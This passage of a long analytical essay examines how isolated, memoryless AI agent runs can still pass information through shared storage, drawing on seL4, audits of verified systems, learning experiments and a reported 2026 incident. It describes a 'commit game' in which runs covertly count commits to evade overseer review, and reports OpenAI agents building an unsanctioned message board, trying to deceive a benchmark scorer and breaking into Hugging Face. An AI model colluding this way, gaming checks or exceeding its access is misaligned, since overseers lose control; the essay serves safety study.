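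They also tested giving each program its own copy of the kernel. With a shared copy, they measured a channel capacity of 9.6 thousandths of a bit. With separate copies, the measured capacity fell to 0.1 thousandths of a bit, no more than they would expect from sampling error.

One-way communication can also leak information in the reverse direction. If program A may send notices to program B, the time sending takes can depend on B's state, so A can learn something about B. This problem was still open in 2023. The seL4 Summit (2026) abstract for a September talk describes options for making such communication truly one-way. It also lists next steps for verifying that seL4 prevents timing channels, so that verification was still incomplete thirteen years after the original proof.

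seL4's designers knew about timing channels and excluded them openly. A user who read the assumptions could add other protections. An omitted channel is more dangerous when nobody has written it down.

### An audit of three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, for assumptions that fail in practice. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for example to keep copies of the same data even if some of them crash.

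In each system, the verified code relies on a small amount of unverified code to send messages and use the disk, which Fonseca and colleagues call the *shim layer*. They read the source code and specifications, and ran the servers with a tool that simulated faults real operating systems and networks permit, such as duplicated messages and half-finished disk writes. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it. They also spent more than eight months searching for errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

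They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer: communication | 5 |
| Shim layer: disk operations | 3 |
| Shim layer: resource limits | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

(One passage of the paper mentions four tool bugs, but its full list contains three.)

Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer could make servers crash or hang. Some also corrupted data or caused wrong answers. For instance, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can deliver a message twice. A server that received an old update a second time would reapply it, overwriting newer data.

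Two of the bugs show how leftover state can defeat a proof:

- When a Verdi server restarts after a crash, it looks for a saved copy of its earlier state. If the operating system couldn't open that file, perhaps because too many files were already open, the server assumed that the file didn't exist. It could then answer requests as if nothing had happened before the crash.
- Chapar used a standard library function to send messages. If a message was too large, sending failed, but the beginning of the message stayed in a buffer inside the library. The function could later attach it to another message, and the receiving server would store data that no client had sent. The library's documentation didn't mention this.

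The buffer is an especially close parallel to a forgotten file, because the developers treated each call to the function as independent of earlier calls even though one call could leave data in the buffer for the next.

Of the 11 bugs, the buffer bug and the three disk bugs come from state the model omitted. In the disk bugs, files were in a condition the developers hadn't allowed for. Most of the others come from wrong assumptions about message sizes, lost or repeated messages, or memory. The audit is therefore better evidence that unverified assumptions fail than that forgotten storage is usually why they fail.

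The count of zero bugs in verified protocols also depends on how one classifies a crash in Verdi. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory on another server and crashed it. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the crash to the shim layer rather than the protocol, because the proof made no claim about memory use.

The other five bugs affected the proofs. IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove the code that detects duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers disagreed that this was a bug, because the property, as they understood it, didn't include that requirement. Another bug meant that the verification software could report success for any program if the component that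 searches for proofs crashed.

Verification is still useful. Eight months of searching turned up no protocol bugs in the verified systems. By comparison, when Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified distributed systems, 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, and every system had at least one protocol bug. They warn against comparing bug totals between the two groups, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts of the verified systems, had no bugs in its shim layer.

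The audit suggests a low-effort check for AI deployments. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that targets the assumptions rather than the verified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. To test whether runs are isolated, an engineer could have one run leave a random string everywhere it can write, then search everything that a later run can read. Finding the string would disprove isolation, but not finding it would be only weak evidence of isolation, because the string might have survived somewhere the engineer didn't search, or information might pass between runs in a form other than text.

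### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The seL4 theorem applies directly to an AI agent running inside a partition, because the proof covers every program there, including one that a language model controls. But Murray and colleagues assume that partitions cannot communicate through external devices, and most coding agents send requests to a model on another company's server and download software from elsewhere. The theorem therefore does not cover two agents in separate partitions that use the same package cache, even if the kernel works perfectly.

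The audit shows only that careful experts can prove a property correctly and still make false assumptions about files and networks. We can't use it to estimate how often this happens with AI agents, because it covers three prototypes and 16 bugs, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications. An ordinary fault, such as a lost message or a crash, could trigger most of the bugs, whereas a channel the model omitted helps AI agents force a breach only if they use it.

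The specifications for seL4 and the distributed systems define how the verified code must behave, but nobody has a comparable specification for what a language model will do with a note it finds. A cautious proof therefore has to assume that the agent might take any action its permissions allow, as the seL4 proof does for programs running on the kernel.

### Labels that follow the data

A channel needs writing, persistence and reading, so an engineer can close it by blocking any one of them. Read-only access prevents writing, and fresh storage for each run prevents persistence. Information-flow labels can restrict what a run reads or what it may do afterward.

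A *label* is a tag that records where a piece of data came from or who may receive it. Suppose the software around an AI agent labels a stranger's email "untrusted" and a salary list "confidential". If the model reads both and then writes a summary, the software gives the summary both labels, because it can't determine which input influenced which sentence. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending confidential text outside the company or running an untrusted command. The model can't override this check, because the check doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

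Tracking labels on text works within a run if the software sees everything that enters and leaves the context. If the text is saved to a file, a later run receives it without the labels unless something also stores them. Whether a label survives between runs therefore depends on the storage system.

One solution is to save the tags with each file, somewhere the agent can't edit them. This fails if the agent writes files indirectly, such as through a script, because the surrounding software may detect only the command and not the files the script changes. The software would then have to tag everything the script could have written, which overestimates what changed in the same way a set of touched addresses does.

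The seL4 proof uses a sturdier method, which labels every memory location and kernel object instead of the information inside. Applied to files, everything in a certain folder would count as confidential, whoever wrote it and however it got there. The label survives between runs because it belongs to the folder. A file loses the label if someone copies it to a folder with a weaker one, or if the agent uploads it to an outside service and a later run downloads it.

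Labels on folders also protect information that a missing file would reveal, which labels on files can't do because there is no file to label. Suppose a run reads a confidential statement and creates an empty file only if the statement is true. A later run that finds no file learns that the statement is false. To prevent this, the folder's label has to cover the list of file names as well.

Under cautious labelling, every file inherits all the tags of the run that wrote it, and every run inherits all the tags of the files it reads. After enough runs, the whole project may count as both confidential and untrusted, and the policy will block ordinary work. Somebody then has to decide which tags can safely be removed. The seL4 policy could accommodate a reviewer in a partition between two others, because it can let information pass from the first partition to the second and from the second to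 the third without allowing a direct flow from the first to the third.

Even if every label survives intact, the assumption that the agent is memoryless may still fail. In the commit game, a run can read the count that earlier runs left in a comment. A policy that checks only outgoing actions will let the run submit a commit, because submitting commits is the agent's job. To stop the attack, the policy would have to prevent the run from reading the count.

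Labels are more useful for claims about what overseers can prevent, because the release job can use them to refuse any script from a folder the agent can write to.

### Fresh storage and read-only access

Giving each run a new disk removes every channel that depends on the old one, including folder names and timestamps, and engineers don't have to decide which files matter. However, the agent loses the notes that help it with long projects, and the reset has to clear all the state left by earlier runs. The failed attempt to reset the cache in seL4 shows that a procedure can look like a full reset and still leave state behind. Engineers also have to check the reset again whenever the system changes, since rebuilding a service can bring back an old channel.

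The limit that Heiser and colleagues found for hardware applies here too. Resetting helps only when runs take turns. If several hundred agents run in parallel and share a folder, erasing it at the end of the day doesn't stop them from exchanging messages before then, so they need separate folders.

Read-only access prevents an agent from leaving notes in documents, but the agent may still be able to change what others observe without editing a file. Lampson's file locks are one example, and Heiser and colleagues note that programs can communicate even if all they share is code that neither can modify. An AI agent that reads a page might increase a view counter, add a line to an access log, or cause a server to keep a copy that makes the next request faster.

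Giving each run its own copy of the documents avoids most of these problems. Lampson suggested copying a file when another program wants to write to it, so that the writer can't tell whether anyone is reading. The seL4 team copied the kernel for the same reason, and the channel they had measured disappeared. Copying uses disk space, but engineers don't have to predict every trace a reader might leave.

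| Measure | What it prevents | What can still carry information |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reading certain data, or acting on them | Files and services that don't keep the labels |
| Fresh storage for each run | Persistence | Outside services, and storage that parallel runs share |
| Read-only access | Writing | Locks, counters, logs and caches that record the reading |
| A separate copy for each run | Detecting that another run read the original | Anything outside the copy |

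All of these measures leave one channel open in a software project, because the agent's work has to persist. Its commits are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, like the bill. He observed that restricting the form of a bill can reduce what it reveals to a few bits or tens of bits. An overseer could similarly delete comments, standardise the formatting and assign branch names. But in the commit game the agent needs to distinguish only three values. A run can record any of these values in sound code by choosing among three reasonable names for a variable, and later runs have to read that code to do their work. In a project like this, proving that the agent can't count its commits is likely to be much harder than having the overseer read all of them.

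## Controlled experiments: learning agents that store information in their surroundings

A memoryless agent that can read and write a file can do whatever it could do with private memory, but the proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists. An agent that learns by trial and error might never find it. Researchers have tested whether learning agents do find such strategies since the 1990s, at first with small programs and a single bit of storage.

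### Learning to use a memory bit

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that picks its actions, to earn more reward. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) describes training agents whose policies used only the current observation. On tasks that required memory, the agents could also set or clear one bit of external memory and see its value. The paper calls this stigmergy, although each agent acted alone.

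In one task, a cart has to drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back, with three locations in between. It can't sense whether it is loaded, so at those locations it can't determine which way to go. The cart can solve this with one bit, which it sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point. It drives toward the loading point while the bit is set and back while the bit is clear.

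Peshkin and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS, over 50 runs of 1,000 trips each. With either algorithm, most runs settled on the shortest trip of nine steps, though a few found it and then lost it. The researchers then added a second loading point, where loading earned a penalty. VAPS still learned a nearly optimal route every time, but SARSA did not, even though the bit was in principle equally useful to both agents. After a bad trip, SARSA marks down every choice equally, while VAPS marks down the unusual choices more, which helps it identify the wrong turn.

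In *The act of remembering* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues investigated why the approach didn't scale to harder problems. In their gravity task, an agent has to reach a cookie while an invisible force pulls it down, so nine out of ten attempts to move up fail. Pressing a button switches the force off. One bit is enough to record whether the agent has pressed the button, but neither of two standard algorithms learned to use the bit consistently.

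Nothing stops the agent from writing a false note. Suppose it records "force off" before it has pressed the button. Its next observation looks as if the cookie is within easy reach, so the learning algorithm may raise its estimate of the value of writing the false note.

Toro Icarte and colleagues replaced the free bit with a memory in which the agent only chooses whether to save its current observation, so it can't record something that never happened. With this memory, agents did better on the gravity task than with the free bit or with an automatic record of the previous observation. On a set of hallway tasks, agents with six slots for saved observations succeeded, while agents with an LSTM (a neural network with internal memory) did no better than chance. In two grid tasks designed to test memory, all 30 runs with three slots reached good policies, while about half of the LSTM runs ended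 with poor ones.

The paper also proves that learning can settle on an inferior policy even when a binary memory is large enough to support the best one. So the size of a store limits what an agent could do with it, but is a poor guide to what the agent will learn to do. An agent may find a log of real events easier to exploit than a blank file, even though the blank file allows more strategies. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which have read plenty of text by people who keep notes and so don't have to discover the practice from rewards.

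### Trails in a grid world

Martin and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary features of an environment can reduce what a learner has to hold internally. Unlike the researchers in these early studies, they did not supply a memory or actions for writing to it.

Their theory uses the strict sense of "artifact" from the example of the folded page, in which seeing an observation o guarantees that the agent saw a different observation o′ earlier. The *Artifact Reduction Theorem* concerns a history H that contains m observations, more than one, with at least one artifact among them. It states that there is a shorter history H′ with m − 1 observations such that

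I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′).

Here Oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, and I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The shorter history therefore predicts the next observation as well as the full one.

To prove this, Martin and colleagues delete o′ from the history. If it occurred k steps before the artifact, a standard rule for mutual information gives

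I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₜ₋ₖ | H′).

The last term is the information the deleted observation would add to H′. It is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, which determines that observation. If a history contains several artifacts that reveal different observations, the same step removes one observation for each artifact.

The proof assumes that the artifact shows when o′ occurred, but the definition requires only that o′ occurred at some point. If a reader may have seen the page unfolded on several days, she can't fill a particular gap in her record from the folded corner alone. The proof therefore works only for artifacts that also fix the time. The theorem is also only about information and doesn't establish whether a learner benefits.

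The researchers had agents search for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Each cell showed a faint random pattern of pixels, and an agent saw the 3 × 3 block of cells around it. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Some agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the visible pixels. Others were deep Q-networks, which estimated these values with a neural network. Both kinds of agent chose their actions using only the current observation.

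"Memory" in these experiments means the number of weights an agent can learn. Weights hold what the agent has learned about the task in general, unlike the private memory of a k-memory strategy.

The table gives the linear agents' average total reward over 30 random seeds.

| Weights per action | No path visible | Shortest path visible | Agent's own fading trail visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
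| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much reward as an agent with 64 weights that could not. Deep Q-networks also did better with the path visible at all eight network sizes.

This is a large effect, but the researchers drew the path and it leads straight to the goal. The agent stored nothing. It learned to read a helpful sign, much as a new coding agent might follow instructions that a colleague left in a repository. The comparison between linear agents also changes two things at once, because an agent with 16 weights sees only the central 4 × 4 pixels, while one with 576 weights sees the whole image. (The deep Q-networks all saw the whole image.)

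Martin and colleagues also tried a longer path, a random path, a path that veers away from the goal, and a set of geometric landmarks. With each, at least one linear agent did significantly better than a larger agent did without markings. The random path and the landmarks don't show the way to the goal, so the agents weren't simply following lines. Perhaps the markings made similar cells easier to tell apart.

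Only the last experiment let an agent's behaviour change what it would later see. As the agent moved, it left a trail that slowly faded. Martin and colleagues used only linear agents here, because deep Q-networks learn from stored past experience and couldn't learn a good policy while the trail kept changing. Agents with a trail earned more reward than those without one at all five sizes. But the paper's test for external memory requires a smaller agent with a trail to do significantly better than a larger agent without one. Only the agent with 256 weights passed, by outperforming the agent with 400.

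Even this result is weaker than it looks, because without a trail the agent with 400 weights did worse than the one with 256. With 256 weights, the trail added 757, only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, so the gain could be due to chance. With 400 weights, it added 1,205, more than three times the standard error. The trail probably helped some agents, but there is little evidence that it took the place of weights.

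Agents earned the same reward of 1 for reaching the goal with or without a trail, and those that used the trail did so because it was in view. Martin and colleagues call this "unintentional memory". It undermines the otherwise plausible argument that an agent won't use its environment as memory if nobody trained it to.

However, the agent never decided to write. The environment drew the trail wherever the agent went, as a server logs every request. Martin and colleagues leave open whether agents can learn to create artifacts on purpose for later use. They also note that their definition requires certainty about the past, although a partly reliable trace could be useful too, and that it covers past observations but not past actions. For example, a trail shows where the agent has been but not which direction it was moving.

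### Learners that influence their own later rounds

An agent can also change its future circumstances without reading any record of the past. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. For example, developers usually want a news recommender to become more accurate only by predicting clicks better, but it can also do so by changing its readers' interests until their clicks are easy to predict.

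One experiment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more in the current round but reduces its reward in the next round by a full point. The training objective counts only the current round, so an agent that learns as intended will defect. An agent that mostly cooperates is giving up reward now for reward in later rounds, which the objective was meant to prevent.

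Agents trained with a basic learning algorithm defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, agents in large populations often cooperated, even though each learner's objective still covered only the current round. A learner that cooperates tends to start its next round in a better position, so it scores well against the other learners and population-based training copies it.

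Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without population-based training, when they used Q-learning alone with an objective that again ignored the future. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action sees cooperation mainly after cooperation, where it earns 0, and defection mainly after defection, where it earns −1/2, so defection no longer looks clearly better.

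The agent in this game observes nothing. Its previous move is environment state that it can't read, so this state adds no new strategies. "Always cooperate" was already a memoryless strategy. The previous move affected the rewards, and so affected which strategy training selected. A proof that covers every memoryless strategy still holds. The result casts doubt on a less formal safety argument, that an agent trained on one run at a time will have no tendency to set up conditions for later runs.

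Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that any cooperation benefited the next learner to arrive. This *context swapping* mostly restored the intended behaviour, but with ten learners and a selection step after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In a more elaborate simulation of a news service, population-based training improved accuracy but also changed readers' interests faster and further, and context swapping did not prevent this. The result shows that changing the training method can strengthen the effect even when the stated objective stays the same. Because the simulation assumes that recommendations change readers' interests, it can't show how strong the effect is in reality.

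The learners were also very small; the policy in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number. The experiments identify a mechanism but don't measure how often it operates when companies train large models.

### Language models with a shared scratch store

Experiments with language models come closer to the systems the guarantees are about. Abrahamsson and colleagues built one that closely resembles the message game. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and access to the same store, where they could save values under names. The prompt described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and never mentioned anyone else.

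Two of the four agents each held half of one problem. In one case, the first agent had to add up the digits of 659838, call the result C_A, and report C_A times C_B. The second had to report the same product, but calculated C_B from the digits of 861298. Each could work out its own half, 39 or 34, but had no way to calculate the other. The other two agents had tasks they could finish alone.

In that case the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All of them first listed the store and found it empty. The two partners saved their halves as C_A and C_B, listed the store again, and each found a name it needed but hadn't written. Both read the missing value and submitted the correct answer, 1326.

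The most informative control replaced the shared store with a private one for each agent and changed nothing else. Joint success fell from 49 of 50 cases to none, and from 47 of 50 to none in a second implementation. Private memory also failed to substitute for a shared store in the message game.

The agents' use of the channel depended on an ordinary instruction in the prompt to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, GPT-6 Astra's agents looked at the store once, while it was still empty, and didn't return. The number of cases in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both implementations. The storage and permissions were the same throughout. A test that finds no communication between instances may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than the instances' isolation.

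Models also differed in whether they saved intermediate results. Some never did and others always did, with no clear relation to how advanced their vendors considered them. They differed much less in whether they read what other agents had written. In 493 of the 501 cases where another agent's entry was visible, at least one agent read such an entry.

The second implementation makes these results more credible than those of a single experiment. Another researcher in the group rebuilt the system from a written protocol, without seeing the original code or results, and both sides fixed their designs and analyses in advance. The main pattern recurred, though one model's rate was 28 percentage points lower than in the original.

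The experiment shows that information passed between agents, but not that the agents meant to communicate. Entries didn't record which agent wrote them, and the prompt described the store as a way to avoid repeating work, so an agent could easily have mistaken its partner's value for one it had saved earlier. Some reads were accidental. Two of the agents with separate tasks both saved a result as "eighth_term", and the second overwrote the first. When the first agent looked up its entry, it found the other agent's number, noted that the value was incorrect, and submitted its own answer.

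A claim about what AI instances can force doesn't depend on their intentions, because a value read by mistake is as useful as one sent on purpose. However, the channel was unusually easy to use in this setup, because the store held only a handful of entries and the task text gave both partners the names C_A and C_B. Instances in a real repository would have to find the relevant file among thousands, without an agreed name for it.

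### Coding agents that share files

On realistic programming tasks, agents often coordinate badly even when they have a communication channel. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assembled 155 pairs of change requests for existing software. In the contradictory pairs, both requests affect the same code and separate solutions can't simply be merged, though a single solution can satisfy both. In the complementary pairs, the two new pieces of code have to fit together.

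Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of the contradictory pairs and 86% of the complementary ones when a single agent received both requests. When two agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other, success fell to 16% and 57%. Three open-weight models showed a similar drop.

Mediratta and colleagues then gave parallel agents either a shared file for updates or a separate store for messages. This recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. The agents usually wrote about the right subject, but some read the messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

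Agents that took turns in one workspace did better, solving about half of the cases. The second agent could read the code the first had written instead of guessing what it would write. Taking turns is also closer to a sequence of stateless runs, in which each run finds the finished work of the one before, so results from parallel agents may understate what successive runs can pass on.

The failures are little reason for comfort, because a channel that is nearly useless for joint engineering can still be more than enough for the attack in the commit game. Two agents writing compatible software have to exchange a good deal of detail on time, while the attack requires only one number from 0 to 2.

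Shared traces can also slow the work down. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents write small web applications in one shared document, without sending each other messages. The study ran each of six tasks 50 times in parallel and 50 times sequentially. Parallel work was 13.1% slower overall. It was 21.1% faster on a tic-tac-toe game but 39.4% slower on a program that animates algorithms.

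On the three tasks where parallel work took longer, the agents also wrote 82–189% more code. Pugachev divides the time by the length of the code and finds that parallel work was faster per character on five of the six tasks. This measure favors parallel work, because users asked for the same application either way and the extra code may not have been useful. Code quality scores fell by 7.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself gave those scores, and nobody compared them with human judgments.

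CodeCRDT also includes a small proof about how agents claim tasks. An agent writes its name next to a task, waits 50 milliseconds, and checks whether its name is still there. Pugachev argues that two agents can never both claim the same task, but this requires every competing claim to arrive within the 50 milliseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds as the median delay for updates and 200 milliseconds as the 95th percentile. If those figures are right, about half of the updates arrive too late, and two agents could each see only their own name and start work. (Another passage gives a delay below 10 milliseconds, which would be short enough.) Here too, the guarantee depends on an assumed property of the shared store that someone has to measure.

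The agents in CodeCRDT used the shared document in both the parallel and the sequential runs, so the comparison measures the effect of working at the same time, not of sharing. The main comparison in *AECP* (2026) has the same problem. One team coordinates through structured artifacts and another through free-form messages, but both work in a shared workspace, where ordinary files can also carry information. A third team works in isolated folders, but a central manager merges the results, so the team's performance reflects the manager's work as well as the lack of sharing.

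*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) treats files as part of the communication network. It records every message and file access as a timed link between two agents or between an agent and a file. In an investigation of isolated runs, such a record could show that one agent wrote a specification and two others read it. It would miss information sent outside the logged events, such as through how long an agent waits before acting.

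### The gap between a trail and a deliberate note

None of these experiments tests whether an agent would use its environment against an overseer. Nobody was trying to stop the agents in the grid world from finding the goal, and the language models were carrying out the tasks in their prompts.

In the commit game, an attacking agent must do several things that these experiments show only separately, if at all. It must record something to help a later run, choose a record that the later run will understand, and submit sound code in the meantime. If the overseer reads comments, the agent must also disguise the record. The grid-world agents could not avoid leaving trails. The arithmetic agents chose what to save, but their prompt suggested that they save it for themselves. Peshkin and colleagues' cart learned to write a bit that would help it later, but the benefit came within the same trip,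 so ordinary rewards could teach it to use the bit.

This kind of learning is harder between runs. If a training method credits each action only with rewards from the same run, the agent gets no credit for writing a note that helps the next run. The prisoner's dilemma experiments show that this restriction can fail, because a selection process may favour whatever improves later rounds. They don't show that this happens with files or with language models. An agent might also work out from its instructions that a note would be useful, without having learned this in training.

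Researchers could test the attack by running the commit game as an experiment. Each run would submit one commit to a project, and an overseer would read only the first few commits. In one condition the repository would persist between runs, and in the other each run would receive a copy that looks the same at every stage. If harmful commits appeared only after the reviews stopped, and only when the repository persisted, that would be evidence that the runs were using the repository to keep track of the stage.

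The researchers could find out what the agents are reading by editing one trace at a time, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did when they placed a partner's value in the store in advance. The researchers might remove a suspicious comment but leave the commit history, or the reverse. An agent could count the commits from the history alone, even if earlier runs left no deliberate message.

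## Observations of working AI agents: planned notes and unplanned message boards

Developers already ask coding agents to leave notes in projects that persist between runs. In 2026, agents also turned shared storage into message boards that nobody had planned. These cases test the assumptions that a proof about stateless, isolated runs would need. They don't refute any theorem, because no published formal proof covered these systems.

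### Notes that developers ask for

Squad is Microsoft software that runs a team of coding agents on one project. Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory* explains that the agents are disposable and the project's files hold whatever the team needs to remember. A coordinator starts a specialist agent for each task. The specialist first reads a description of its role, the team's past decisions, its own history on the project and a note on the current focus. It then does the task, writes down what it learned and any decision that affects others, and exits. The next agent "reconstructs continuity from files". The files are in the code repository, so people can review and undo every change.

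Each specialist in Squad is a stateless instance, but the team as a whole retains information between runs. Someone who modelled Squad with memoryless agents would leave out this memory, which the whole design relies on. They might then prove that the agents cannot force an outcome that takes several runs to prepare, but the proof would not apply to Squad.

The notes can be short. In its own benchmark, Microsoft cut the memory that an agent loads from 3,540 bytes to 1,601 and found that recall didn't get worse. The attack in the commit game needs only three different contents, and 1,601 bytes allow more than 10^3,855, although most of those wouldn't be readable text.

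Squad also ran into a problem that doesn't arise in the game G[k], where the store always holds what its one user last wrote. Early on, several Squad agents added lines to the same files at nearly the same time. Each change made sense alone, but the combined file was nonsense, and Git, which tracks changes to the project, didn't always report a conflict. Now each agent writes its decisions to a separate file, and a single component merges them. A model that includes a file with several writers therefore needs a rule for what simultaneous writes produce. If the rule makes the file more reliable than it is, the model overstates what the agents can do, but a proof that they cannot force an outcome still holds for the real agents.

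Some of Squad's rules are in the notes, and others are in ordinary code that checks an agent's action before carrying it out. This code can block writes outside certain folders, or stop an agent from editing a file after a reviewer has rejected its work. Microsoft treats a rule in the prompt as a request and a check in code as a boundary. In a proof, a claim that overseers can prevent something has to rely on a boundary, because the agent is free to ignore a request.

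In its advice on long scientific computing projects, Anthropic calls the progress log the agent's "portable long-term memory". It considers the record of failed approaches the most important part, because later sessions would otherwise try them again.

A list of failures helps an attacker for the same reason. A memoryless agent that follows a fixed rule will repeat a failed first attempt on its next run. With a list of what has already failed, successive runs can try the alternatives one at a time.

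Removing the notes would make a memoryless model of these agents more accurate, but the problems that the notes solve would return. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* summarises work that Anthropic published in November 2025. Agents that lost their memory between sessions left features unfinished, repeated work or declared a project complete too early. In Anthropic's solution, the first agent sets up a list of features, a repository and a progress file, and each later agent adds a piece to the project. These accounts are good evidence that developers expect one run to act on what another wrote, but weak evidence of how well the notes work, because the developers are describing their own designs.

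### Notes in a package repository

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents left notes in the company's research systems, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. The best-documented notes come from tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Each agent ran in its own container, a closed-off computing environment, without open access to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal package repository.

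In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this chronology:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run can't reach a file it needs and leaves a note asking others to upload it |
| 13 May | Other agents find such notes and start to add their own |
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an evaluation that uses the repository as a message board, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
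| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the repository unavailable |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the repository offline and brings a rebuilt one into service |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects its agents to the break-in and stops the evaluation |

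The first note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent could leave it using the credentials that OpenAI had given its agents for installing software, so it didn't need to break in. The notes may not have been the first traces the agents left, because OpenAI's list of events includes a file that agents wrote to the repository on 20 April.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used the main board that appeared on 8 July. By 13 July, these agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

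Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. Even before they left deliberate notes, agents could notice one another, because the repository did not keep its users' activity separate and an agent could see what others had been installing. This was stigmergy through a trace that agents left automatically, like the trail in the grid world.

OpenAI found a similar progression in training. Agents first wrote notes into shared infrastructure "as a form of external memory" or to test how a system worked. Other agents came across the notes, inferred that they weren't alone and began using the same place to collaborate. In the game models' terms, a store that one player used as private memory became a channel between players. The writer didn't have to intend this, as in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues.

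### What the notes made possible

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents wanted a general way to make the automatic scorer accept a failed task. Within hours, they had worked out what the flags must be. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

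The board gave them three things that a single run lacked.

The message board preserved information through resets. The containers occasionally crashed and returned to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory of what it had done since then. The agent's messages on the board remained, and agents apparently began to keep backup copies of their notes there.

The main board also let a later run take over from an earlier one. About ten hours after the board appeared, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself and asked for notes. The founder had much less computing budget left than the new agent, so it posted a file of its findings and handed over the work. After reading that a piece of code had already been inspected, the successor decided not to inspect it again. It then assigned tasks to hundreds of agents, some of which passed their tasks on to others.

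Finally, the board collected information that no agent could observe while running. An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it never sees its own grading. Some agents left behind small programs that posted a report when grading began. Most attempts failed, but at least one revealed the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. A model that pools everything the agents observe wouldn't include this information, because it appeared after the agent had stopped. The modeller would have to treat the leftover program as another member of the coalition.

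These programs did not help the agents that left them, and they could cause an agent to fail its task. Agents ran other experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own chances of success if the experiments went wrong. In one case, an agent with plenty of budget left agreed to end its run early for an experiment after the others pressed it to. Claims about coalition ability do not assume that agents with separate tasks have no reason to help one another, though an informal safety argument might.

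The agents' coordination was imperfect. They introduced rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing one another's plans, but one agent waited only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Anyone could post under any name, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. Only 429 messages had signatures by the end of 13 July. The agents also put a lot of effort into predicting container resets but never succeeded.

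Wijk and colleagues still think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. They add that this is hard to establish without further experiments, and that the agents never found what they were looking for, a general way around the scorer. The agents got much further against Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

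### Why the rebuild did not end the messages

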